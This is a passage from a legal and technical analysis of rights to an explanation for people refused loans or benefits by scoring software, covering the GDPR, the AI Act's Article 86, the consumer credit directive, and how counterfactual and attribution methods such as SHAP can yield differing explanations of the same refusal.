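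The SCHUFA judgment may help claimants whom software merely flags as suspicious. If a benefits office suspends payment almost every time the software flags someone, the flag has much the same role as a low credit score, and there is a good argument for calling it a decision. That argument is weak if an investigator properly examines each case before anything happens to the claimant.

Even where the right fully applies, a woman who learns how the bank used her data cannot tell from that whether the model gives women worse scores than men with the same record, because she would need other people's results. Only individuals hold the right, so a small company refused a loan cannot invoke it on its own behalf. The applicant also has to ask for an explanation, so a bank can send a refusal letter without reasons and still comply with Article 15, provided it answers properly if asked.

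### The proposal to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. These changes are in a separate bill from the similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Parliament and the Council have not adopted the bill with the GDPR changes.

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions based on contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Commission wanted to replace this right with a rule allowing controllers to take such decisions if one of those three conditions applies. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

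The two wordings have similar formal effects, because an automated decision that met none of the conditions would be unlawful under either. But the order could influence courts in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

A change to the contract condition would probably have mattered more in practice. At present, a bank that automates its loan decisions has to argue that automation is *necessary* for the contract, which is difficult if its staff could decide instead. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even if a human could also take the decision, so more banks could lawfully automate loan refusals.

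This would not in itself weaken the right to an explanation, because the Commission left Article 15(1)(h) unchanged. It might even increase the number of people who have that right, since a refusal triggers it only if it is fully automated. The people who gained the right would lose an initial human decision, though they could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

Another part of the bill could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try this argument on an applicant who wants an explanation in order to contest a rejection. The argument should fail, because the CJEU described contesting the decision as the main purpose of the information, but a reluctant company could still use it to dispute a request.

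The governments in the Council were cautious about changing Article 22 from the start. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a pro-automation lobbying paper from April in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the Council's second draft hardly differed from the present article. Because the two papers take opposite sides but describe the Council's approach similarly, their description is probably accurate.

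In the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, the recital on Article 22 again refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. It adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The lobbying paper had already raised the concern that such a comparison might have to include decisions by humans, which would bring back the old obstacle.

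The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main points as the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, and does not mention automated decisions.

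Parliament has yet to settle its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site that scores members on privacy. On 19 November 2026, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions and others urged legislators not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification. The French human rights league (LDH) published the coalition's statement as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

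## What did the adopted Act add, and how does it compare with the GDPR?

Parliament and the Council added three duties for deployers to the AI Act that concern people refused a service. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 lets an affected person demand an explanation of a decision. Most of this has no practical effect yet, and since November 2026 the EU's consumer credit directive has given refused borrowers a stronger right.

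### Notice that a system is in use

The duty to notify in Article 26(11) applies whenever a system listed in Annex III makes a decision about a person or helps somebody else make it. In a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe this duty as much wider than the right to an explanation. It applies even if the decision has no serious effects and the person has not asked to be notified. The bank must therefore notify the applicants it accepts as well as those it refuses.

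People rarely ask for an explanation of software they have never heard of, so Article 86 depends heavily on this notice. The Act does not say when the bank must give it. Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses, recommends giving notice when the company collects people's data and again when it announces the decision. The second notice probably matters more, because a refusal letter gives the applicant a reason to read carefully. The manual also advises companies to mention the right to an explanation, which recital 93 calls for but Article 26(11) does not.

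If the bank says nothing, the applicant may suspect that software scored her but be unable to prove it. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that objective signs of such scoring, including how common it is in the sector, should oblige the company to give some account of how it decided. Courts may or may not accept this argument, but the threat of a fine is more certain. A deployer that fails to give notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

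### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services have to carry out the assessment for almost every kind of system in Annex III. Other companies have to do so only if they use AI for credit scoring or for life or health insurance.

Before first using the scoring software, the bank must describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups of people the software is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. The bank must also set out how staff will oversee the software and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

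The bank has to use the provider's manual to assess the risks. The adopted Article 13 lets the provider leave out performance figures for young or disabled applicants when it considers such figures inappropriate. If it does, the bank may have little evidence about the groups most at risk.

The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, let a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy in the relevant parts. This saves banks from writing the same thing twice, but it could also encourage them to reuse a document about data security and lawful processing where the AI Act requires one about discrimination.

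Article 27 does not require the bank to publish its assessment. Public authorities must put a summary of the findings in the EU database when they register their use of a system, so a benefit claimant can at least read that. The loan applicant benefits only if the assessment leads the bank to behave differently.

### Article 86: the conditions

Of the three additions, only Article 86 lets individuals claim something for themselves. The 2026 amendments did not change the text adopted in 2024, which is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

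#### Who can ask, and whom

The right belongs to "any affected person" subject to the decision. The Research Institute thinks this could include companies, since the article, unlike Article 26(11), is not limited to natural persons. For credit, this would make little difference because Annex III covers only the scoring of natural persons.

The request goes to the deployer, so an applicant cannot demand an explanation from the company that developed the software. If a credit agency ran the system and sold the score to the bank, it is less clear whom she should ask. In the Research Institute's view, she can probably ask the agency, because it uses the system under its own authority and its score can count as a preliminary decision. A GDPR access request would tell her which agency it was. But the bank might then argue that it only received a score and is not a deployer, although only the bank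 knows how much the score affected its decision.

The right to explanation covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those listed under critical infrastructure. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that the Article 6(3) filter could undermine the right, because a system no longer needs explaining once its provider has classified it as harmless. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that result if the provider has used the filter validly. But they think a deployer that used a high-risk system only for a minor task must still explain that use. Providers of credit scoring systems cannot use the filter, so this problem mainly affects benefit claimants.

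#### How much the output has to count

The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output", but it can be a human decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so a bank cannot avoid Article 86 simply by having an employee sign the refusal.

Recital 171 is narrower than Article 86 because it describes decisions based "mainly" on the output. If the loan officer gave equal weight to the score, the applicant's bank statements and a call to her employer, the recital, taken literally, would exclude the refusal. On that reading, Article 86 would cover little more than the GDPR has since the SCHUFA judgment, which extended the rule on automated decisions to credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly".

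Wendehorst and Dorffner reject the literal reading because it would mean that legislators passed a provision that adds nothing. They would apply the provision to any use of the system that by its nature can materially influence the result. The Research Institute similarly asks whether the output was relevant to the decision and played more than a subordinate role in it.

The argument about added value is weaker than it looks, because Parliament drafted the right months before SCHUFA. Even a narrow version would have added a good deal then, so the overlap may be unintended. A better reason for the broad reading is that the article itself doesn't include the word "mainly". On that reading, the right covers the officer's refusal, because a score that makes up a third of the case can easily change the outcome.

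#### Harm as the affected person sees it

The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this depends on her own view of the harm, she can ask for information that could reveal discrimination without first proving it. The Research Institute advises her to explain in her request how the decision affects her, unless this is obvious.

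The grammar leaves it unclear whether the condition about harm also applies to decisions with legal effects. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think those effects must be negative too. On that view, a borrower whose application succeeds cannot demand an explanation. If she got the loan at a high interest rate, the Research Institute's advice to interpret the condition broadly in doubtful cases would help her.

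Lawyers also disagree about purely financial harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no right to a loan, so it would help a refused applicant to cite a right the Charter does protect, such as non-discrimination or data protection. Benefit claimants have an easier task, because the Charter recognises an entitlement to social security.

### What the deployer has to explain

Under Article 86, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not elaborate on either.

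The Research Institute's manual recommends that the company's answer give the main reasons, show how much each criterion influenced the result, state which data about the person the company used, and describe roughly how the system works. It should also say whether an employee could have corrected the output and, if so, whether anyone did. A rating of low, medium or high would be enough to describe the system's overall contribution.

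The manual presents some of these items as required, but the law does not clearly require all of them. The negotiators removed the reference to input data from Parliament's draft, so a bank could object to listing all the data it used. But it could hardly describe the main elements of the refusal without mentioning the missed payment that caused it.

The bank might reasonably tell the woman in the loan case that the software scored her at 412, that she would normally need 450, and that a missed payment last spring accounted for most of the difference. It would add that the officer could have approved the loan anyway but decided against it after reading her bank statements.

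The clearest addition Article 86 makes to a GDPR explanation is the part about the officer. That part could also help her use the GDPR, because her rights under that law depend on how closely the bank follows its scores, and she otherwise has no good way to find that out. If the bank replies that officers may depart from a score only with a manager's permission, she has evidence that it draws strongly on the score.

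The Act sets no deadline for the answer. The Research Institute suggests applying the GDPR's one-month limit and its rule that the answer is normally free.

#### Exceptions and overlap

Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with EU law. As with the similar clause in the GDPR, a government could use this to keep parts of its fraud detection confidential. The Research Institute thinks trade secrets can limit an explanation but cannot justify withholding all information, which is also the position under the GDPR.

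Article 86(3) is harder to interpret, because the right applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide for it elsewhere. The words "to the extent" suggest an item-by-item comparison, in which the GDPR covers the logic behind a score and Article 86 still covers the system's role, though one could also read them as excluding Article 86 whenever a person has some other right to an explanation. The Research Institute recommends that companies assume Article 86 applies in doubtful cases and answer under both laws in one letter. This takes little extra work, and the applicant does not need to know which law she is invoking.

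#### If the deployer does not answer

Enforcement is the weakest part of Article 86. The Act sets maximum fines for a list of duties that does not include Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that member states must still provide an effective penalty, because Article 99(1) covers every infringement, but have wide discretion over what it is. The 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office fine breaches of any provision, but only for the systems it supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms.

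An applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but unlike a complaint to a data protection authority, this is not designed to enforce her own rights. She can also sue for the explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that to get damages, she would have to show that the bank broke Article 86, that the breach kept her from challenging the refusal effectively, and that her challenge would have succeeded. The AI Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's rule on compensation for non-material harm, such as distress.

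Cheaper routes may be closed to a woman whom the bank refused a loan. Austria's consumer conciliation bodies, for example, can deal with disputes only if the parties have concluded a contract, so they can hear a borrower's complaint about the terms of her loan but not a complaint from someone who was refused one. If an Austrian office ignores a benefit claimant's request, the claimant has no formal decision to appeal against, and Wendehorst and Dorffner urge the government to create a procedure for such cases.

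Unlike the 2021 proposal, the adopted AI Act falls under the EU directive on representative actions, so approved organisations such as consumer groups can go to court over breaches that harm consumers collectively. Such an action is more likely to succeed against a bank that never answers requests than against one that answered a single request badly.

### The right in the consumer credit directive

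Under Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, a consumer has rights against the lender if the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". These rights apply even if the lender used a simple scorecard rather than AI, the system is not high-risk, or a human made the final decision.

She can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive treats these as parts of a right to human intervention, which the lender must tell her about.

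An explanation is easier to use when the law also limits what the lender may consider. As Wendehorst and Dorffner point out, the directive requires the assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks. If the explanation shows that the bank looked at an applicant's social media posts, she can tell that something is wrong without any knowledge of statistics.

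The directive mostly covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. It excludes mortgages, and the separate directive on mortgages contains no comparable right to an explanation. It also binds member states rather than lenders, so each country has to turn it into national law. The national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, an applicant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private bank.

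### The four laws compared

| | Proposal, 2021 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Adopted Act, Article 86 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None that an individual could invoke | Automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Decision based on an Annex III system's output, with effects the person considers harmful | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
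| Who must explain | Nobody | Controller | Deployer | Lender |
| Content | Instructions for the user only | Logic involved, and how the person's data led to the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| If a human decides | No right in any case | No right, unless the human relies heavily on the output | Right remains if the output counted enough | Right remains |
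| Remedy | None for the individual | Human intervention, contesting the decision, complaint, court, damages | Complaint to a market surveillance authority; otherwise mostly national law | Review of the assessment and the decision; otherwise mostly national law |

#### A refused loan

Suppose the officer in the loan case read the score of 412, considered the applicant's bank statements and then refused her the loan. Under the 2021 proposal, she would have had no right to demand anything. Under the GDPR, she gets an explanation of the score only if the officer relied on it so heavily that it effectively decided the outcome.

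The consumer credit directive entitles her to an explanation because the assessment involved automated processing, however heavily the officer relied on the score. She can also have the bank review her application, which neither Article 86 nor the ordinary right of access provides. Article 86 adds very little for her, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the directive already entitles her to learn how the processing affected the decision.

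If she wanted a mortgage instead, the directive would not apply, and neither would the GDPR right if the officer really weighed the evidence. Article 86 would then be her main claim under EU law. The same is true of someone a life insurer turns down after an employee has considered a risk score, and of a customer refused a phone contract after a genuine human review.

#### A stopped benefit

Suppose software recommends stopping a man's housing benefit, and a caseworker looks at the file and agrees. The proposal would have given the claimant nothing either. The consumer credit directive doesn't cover his case, and the GDPR helps him only if caseworkers nearly always follow the software's recommendations.

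Article 86 fits his situation. Stopping a benefit has legal effects, the software is on the Act's high-risk list, and he keeps the right even though a caseworker was involved, as long as the decision relied enough on the software's recommendation. National law usually entitles him to reasons already, but an office can give a valid reason, such as a partner's income above the limit, without mentioning any software. Under Article 86 he could find out that software flagged his case and whether the caseworker checked the result. If the software had confused his partner with somebody else, he would then know where to look for the mistake.

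Fraud detection is a harder case. AlgoSoc uses it as an example of what the GDPR misses, because the software only selects people whom officials then investigate. If the office stops a benefit because an investigator found undeclared income, it can say that the decision rested on the investigation and not on the software's output. Article 86 is more likely to cover an earlier decision to suspend payment during the investigation.

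### Does Article 86 add real protection?

AlgoSoc concluded in April 2024 that the new right "lingers in the shadow" of the one in the GDPR, citing the SCHUFA judgment, the Article 6(3) filter and the rule on overlap. It still considered the right valuable as a last resort, particularly for only partly automated decisions about public services.

After the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment confirmed that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, Radtke argued in *Right to explanation* that this right and the one in Article 86 of the AI Act cover almost the same decisions, and that the GDPR takes priority. On this view, Article 86 matters mainly for the information it adds about the AI system's role in the decision. That information could still be useful, for example to somebody bringing a product liability claim.

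This argument is partly convincing. AlgoSoc had suggested that Article 86 would help where a system uses anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover. Radtke answers that any decision about a specific person can be traced back to that person and so involves personal data. That is certainly true of loans and benefits. But the use of personal data is only one of the GDPR's conditions. The decision must also be solely automated or largely determined by a score, and Radtke says little about refusals in which an employee genuinely decides.

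Wendehorst and Dorffner also think that Article 86 has lost much of its importance because of SCHUFA and special laws such as the consumer credit directive. Their judgement deserves some weight, since Wendehorst had proposed such individual rights in an earlier opinion for the same ministry and had no obvious reason to play them down. *Déjà vu?* (2025), a peer-reviewed comparison of Article 86 with Article 22 of the GDPR, is more favourable, concluding that the new right gives complementary protection despite the similarities.

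The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because how much Article 86 adds depends on who was refused and how the decision was made. It adds almost nothing for consumers refused an ordinary loan, and little for anyone refused by a fully automated system. It adds most for benefit claimants, mortgage applicants and insurance customers whose cases a person decided with the help of software. How many of them it protects will depend on how courts interpret the word "mainly". If courts read it literally, Article 86 will add little for this group too, as the sceptics argue.

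AlgoSoc also suggested that people might find it easier to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation, logs and instructions than to make a request under Article 86. That seems doubtful for someone who has just lost a benefit, because they would have to start a lawsuit, while an Article 86 request only requires a letter.

### When the new rules apply

The AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except where Article 113 sets a different date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that legislators postponed everything. Article 113, as amended in July 2026, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules on classification, the requirements for systems, and most duties of providers and deployers. The postponed duties include those in Articles 26(11) and 27,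 so banks do not yet have to give notice or assess the effect on fundamental rights.

Article 86's formal starting date is still 2 August 2026, the date listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page before the amendment, because the article is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Commentators had complained that it belonged next to Article 26, with the other duties of deployers. Had it been placed there, the delay would have covered it.

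#### Can anyone use Article 86 before December 2027?

A bank has a good argument that nobody can yet claim an explanation under Article 86. That article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The bank can say that Article 86 covers no system until Article 6(2) applies.

An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 by name. The reasons for the delay were late standards and missing authorities, and neither prevents a bank from explaining why it refused someone credit.

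Article 111(2), on systems already in use, is a bigger obstacle for her. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design changes significantly from that date. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include deployers among operators. Any scoring system that a bank uses in December 2026 is in service before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027. On this wording, the bank does not now have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

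She could still argue that the exemption concerns the design and sale of products, while each refusal is a new decision. Recital 39 of the amending regulation slightly supports this argument because it justifies the exemption by the time providers need. But Article 111(2) exempts operators from "this Regulation" as a whole, except for the banned practices in Article 5. Legislators evidently considered which rules should apply to old systems anyway and did not include Article 86. The better view is that Article 86 has applied since August but gives hardly anyone an enforceable claim before December 2027.

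The right to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 has also applied since August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to set up these authorities by the August deadline.

#### Old systems after 2027

The exemption continues after December 2027. A bank that does not change its scoring model could refuse people in 2032 without having to notify them or explain anything under the AI Act. The exemption can also cover software bought after December 2027 because, according to recital 39, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. If a company sells a scoring product to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling it to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

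A lot therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This test does not work well for old systems because they never had a conformity assessment. If a bank retrains an old model every year on new loans, there is no assessment to show whether the retraining was planned. Banks will presumably call retraining routine maintenance, while an applicant could argue that new weights make it a different model.

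For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Until then, a benefits office using an old system can refuse a request under Article 86, and the man who lost his housing benefit has to rely on national law and, if the software effectively decided his case, on the GDPR. The consumer credit directive has no exemption for old software, so where national law implements it, a woman refused a consumer loan this December can ask the bank to explain a score from a model built in 2019.

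## What can explanation methods reliably say about a refusal?

A bank that has to explain a refusal must first find out why its software gave the applicant a low score. If the software uses a short formula, an employee can do this with a calculator. If it combines hundreds of inputs, the bank needs a second program to explain the score, and such programs can produce several different explanations of the same refusal, all of them true. These programs are also poor at showing whether the refusal was a mistake, which is what many applicants most want to know.

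### A refusal that anyone can recalculate

Imagine a lender that scores applicants with this formula:

*Score = 600 + 0.05 × (monthly income − 2,000) − 4 × (debt ratio − 30) − 40 × missed payments*

The debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repaying existing debts. One applicant earns €2,200 a month, has a debt ratio of 40% and has missed one payment. Her income adds 10 points to the initial 600, and her debt ratio and missed payment each subtract 40. The lender requires a score of 560 and refuses her because she scores 530.

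She is 30 points short. The lender could truthfully tell her any of the following:

- If she had earned €600 more a month, she would have scored 560 and got the loan.
- If her debt ratio had been 32.5%, she would also have scored 560.
- If she had not missed a payment, she would have scored 570.

Counterfactual explanations describe how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, proposed them with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better decision next time, without making companies disclose their models. The CJEU's remark about variations in the data describes much the same kind of explanation.

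Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactual explanations work with any model and that laypeople find them easy to follow. Some time between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what would have happened if things had been different.

#### Which counterfactual is the closest?

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for a changed version of the application that would have succeeded and that differs as little as possible from the real one. In the method that Wachter and her co-authors proposed, the program minimises the gap between the new result and the result the applicant needs, plus the size of the changes multiplied by a weight.

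Someone has to decide how to measure the size of each change, because the formula doesn't determine which measure is right. In percentage terms, the change in debt is smaller, since an extra €600 raises the applicant's income by 27%, while a debt ratio of 32.5% is 19% below her present one. But suppose the lender divides each change by how much applicants typically differ, say €1,000 in income and 10 points in debt ratio. The results are 0.6 for income and 0.75 for debt, so the change in income is smaller. Countless combinations of the two changes would also reverse the refusal, such as €200 more income and a debt ratio 5 points lower.

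The best choice depends partly on what the applicant wants. Huang and Grote separate recourse, which means getting a different decision in future, from contesting, which means getting a past decision revoked. She can use the statement about her debts to plan a new application, but she can't undo a missed payment. If she never missed one, the statement about the missed payment is the only one of the three that reveals the error.

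#### Inputs that move together

The statement about income is true but misleading, because it is based on her debt ratio staying at 40%. She spends €880 a month on repayments, and if that amount stayed the same, a higher income would lower the ratio. A raise of €261 would add 13 points directly and another 17 by lowering her debt ratio to about 35.8%. She therefore needs less than half the raise the lender told her she needed.

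In this case, anyone who knows how the lender calculates the ratio can spot the problem. In a larger model, the links between inputs are often statistical. For example, people who change jobs may also move house, and a program that changes one input at a time doesn't account for this unless its designers build in the link.

### How much did each factor count?

A lender could explain a refusal by telling the applicant how many points each factor took off her score. This method, called feature attribution, requires a baseline, because a factor can lower her score only relative to some other value it might have had.

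| Factor | Her value | Compared with an income of €2,000, a ratio of 30% and no missed payments | Compared with an income of €2,600, a ratio of 25% and no missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,200 | +10 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | −40 | −60 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 | −40 |
| Baseline score | | 600 | 650 |
| Her score | | 530 | 530 |

Both columns add up correctly. Her income helps her in the first because she earns more than that column's imaginary applicant, and hurts her in the second because she earns less. The first baseline consists of numbers that happen to appear in the formula, while the second might be the lender's typical successful customer, and a lender could defend using either.

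It could also compare her with people who have an income of €2,000, a debt ratio of 30% and one missed payment, and who score 560. Her income then adds 10 points, her debt ratio subtracts 40 and the missed payment has no effect, because the people in the comparison missed one too. A letter that used this baseline would give her debt ratio as the only reason for the refusal. If the missed payment was a clerical error, she would have no reason to check for one.

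SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, was introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017. It normally compares the applicant with a set of reference people instead of one. For a simple additive formula like the lender's, this amounts to multiplying each weight by the gap between her value and the set's average. Whoever picks the reference set therefore has the same influence as whoever picks the baseline in the table.

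### Why complex models make this worse

The invented formula only adds and subtracts, so once the lender has fixed a baseline, there is just one sensible answer to how much each factor affected the score. That changes when two factors interact. If the lender takes a further 30 points from anyone with both a debt ratio above 35% and a missed payment, the applicant scores 500. Compared with the first baseline, her debts and the missed payment together lower her score by 110 points, but it is no longer obvious how much of that is due to the missed payment alone.

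- An analyst who starts from the baseline applicant and adds only the missed payment gets 40 points.
- An analyst who starts from the real applicant and removes only the missed payment gets 70, because her score rises from 500 to 570.
- An analyst who averages the two gets 55.

Mathematicians call this average a Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing joint winnings among players, and SHAP applies it to models. Conveniently, the shares for debts and missed payments add up to exactly 110. But the average is only a convention for splitting the extra 30 points, and the other two answers are just as correct as descriptions of the formula.

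#### Methods that disagree

A model for real loans may contain thousands of such interactions. Bordt and colleagues argue that for complicated models there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input contributed, so every method has to rely on assumptions. They ran four methods on a single prediction about one person, from a model with 12 inputs. In SHAP's results, the first input contributed strongly, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth.

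Bordt and colleagues wanted to show that these methods are bound to differ because they measure different properties of the model, a point that a defender of the methods could also make. The difference matters because the law requires an explanation without specifying which property it should describe. An applicant who reads that her address was the main factor is unlikely to know that another standard method would have named her job.

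Counterfactuals vary in the same way. On a well-known set of German credit data with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also found that, for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for a second kind, although both models had reached the same decision.

#### Correlated inputs and applicants who do not exist

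When inputs are correlated, two models can make nearly the same predictions in different ways. If people with high debts also tend to miss payments, one model may rely mostly on debts and another mostly on missed payments. In an experiment with diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions. SHAP could still give different explanations for a case on which they agreed. Each explanation may have been faithful to its own model, but there was little reason to prefer one model to the other.

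Correlation can also make explanations unreliable because many methods measure the effect of one input by replacing it with another person's value and leaving the rest unchanged. This can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The training data contains nobody like this, so the model's output means little, yet it goes into the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this by changing the model's outputs only for impossible applicants, which changes the explanations without changing the decision for any real applicant.

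Another result suggests that looking reasonable is a poor test of an explanation. The same researchers trained one model on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, and another of the same kind on random labels, so that it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart.

#### The bank chooses

In a cooperative setting, such as when engineers look for faults in their own model, several explanations can be an advantage. A refused applicant and her bank are in what Bordt and colleagues call an adversarial setting, because she wants grounds to challenge the decision and the bank would rather not supply them. The bank or its supplier chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without lying, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that another choice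 was more correct.

This shows only what a bank could do. Many banks probably run a standard tool with its default settings, if only because searching for the most convenient explanation of every refusal takes effort. But somebody chose those settings too, and the applicant cannot tell whether a choice was innocent or calculated.

The paper advises outside examiners who can query a model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. For example, an equality body could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The authors also expect interpretable models to avoid much of the problem. None of this helps an applicant who has no access to the model and wants to know about one decision.

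### The closest counterfactual can be too hard to find

For the invented scorecard, finding the smallest sufficient change takes a line of algebra. In their review *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report that the search is also quick for single decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions. For neural networks and models that combine many trees, the search is NP-hard, so most experts believe that no fast method will always work.

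Finding a counterfactual that is nearly the closest can also be hard. Artelt and colleagues proved this for simple neural networks, combinations of trees, and models that judge people by the most similar earlier cases, all with yes-or-no inputs. Unless P equals NP, which few experts expect, no fast method for these models can guarantee a result close to the best one, even if "close" allows for a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. A bank with such a model might tell an applicant to change five things and be unable to rule out that changing one would have been enough.

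These results concern the worst case and are not a practical obstacle for small models. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible applications, which a computer can check one by one in moments. A model with 100 such inputs has more than 10³⁰, too many to check this way. The new proofs also do not cover continuous inputs, such as income measured to the cent.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that developers stop looking for the best counterfactual and aim for a reasonable one, which existing methods often find. For a refused applicant, the difficulty of finding the best counterfactual is probably a less serious problem than ambiguity, because even a perfect search would find only the closest counterfactual by a measure the lender had chosen.

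### Explanation Cards

Applicants can also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. Her bank tells her she would need $14,000 in the account to get a loan, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years.

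She is assuming that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her chances and that turning 34 would make no difference. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. The bank has shown only that one particular changed application would succeed, so if its model is complex, all three assumptions could be false.

An Explanation Card would state how far the advice holds. The paper's sample card, for a model trained on old German credit data, advises a borrower without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger deposit also works, as long as she does not open a checking account. The advice holds regardless of her housing and any other loans, but a new job or another dependant might change it.

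This condition is odd because many people would expect a checking account to help a borrower. The card lists it without a reason, but a consumer group could ask the lender about it because it is disclosed. A card for the applicant who scored 530 would be less surprising. It might show that a debt ratio of 32.5% or lower is enough, provided that her income does not fall and she misses no more payments.

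The sample card describes a decision tree, and a developer can work out such limits fairly easily for that kind of model. For a complex model, the advice might hold only for applications almost identical to the one described, and an honest lender would have to say on the card that it is nearly useless. That would still be better than letting her save for two years. But the lender writes the card and chooses its counterfactual, so cards do more to prevent misreading than to stop a lender that wants to steer her away from its weak points. Two of the authors, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, had focused on such steering in their 2022 paper.

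### Can an explanation show that the refusal was wrong?

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model may not show whether the refusal was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a lender can be wrong by its own standards.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and refuses an applicant because its model estimates her chance at 85%. If 93% of people with her data repay, the refusal is wrong given the information the lender had. If only 85% repay, the refusal is right given that information, but it is still wrong about her if she would have repaid.

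Researchers have often hoped that applicants could find mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea mathematically for three methods:

- A counterfactual might show that €5 more income would have changed the result, which conflicts with the intuition that lenders should treat nearly identical people alike.
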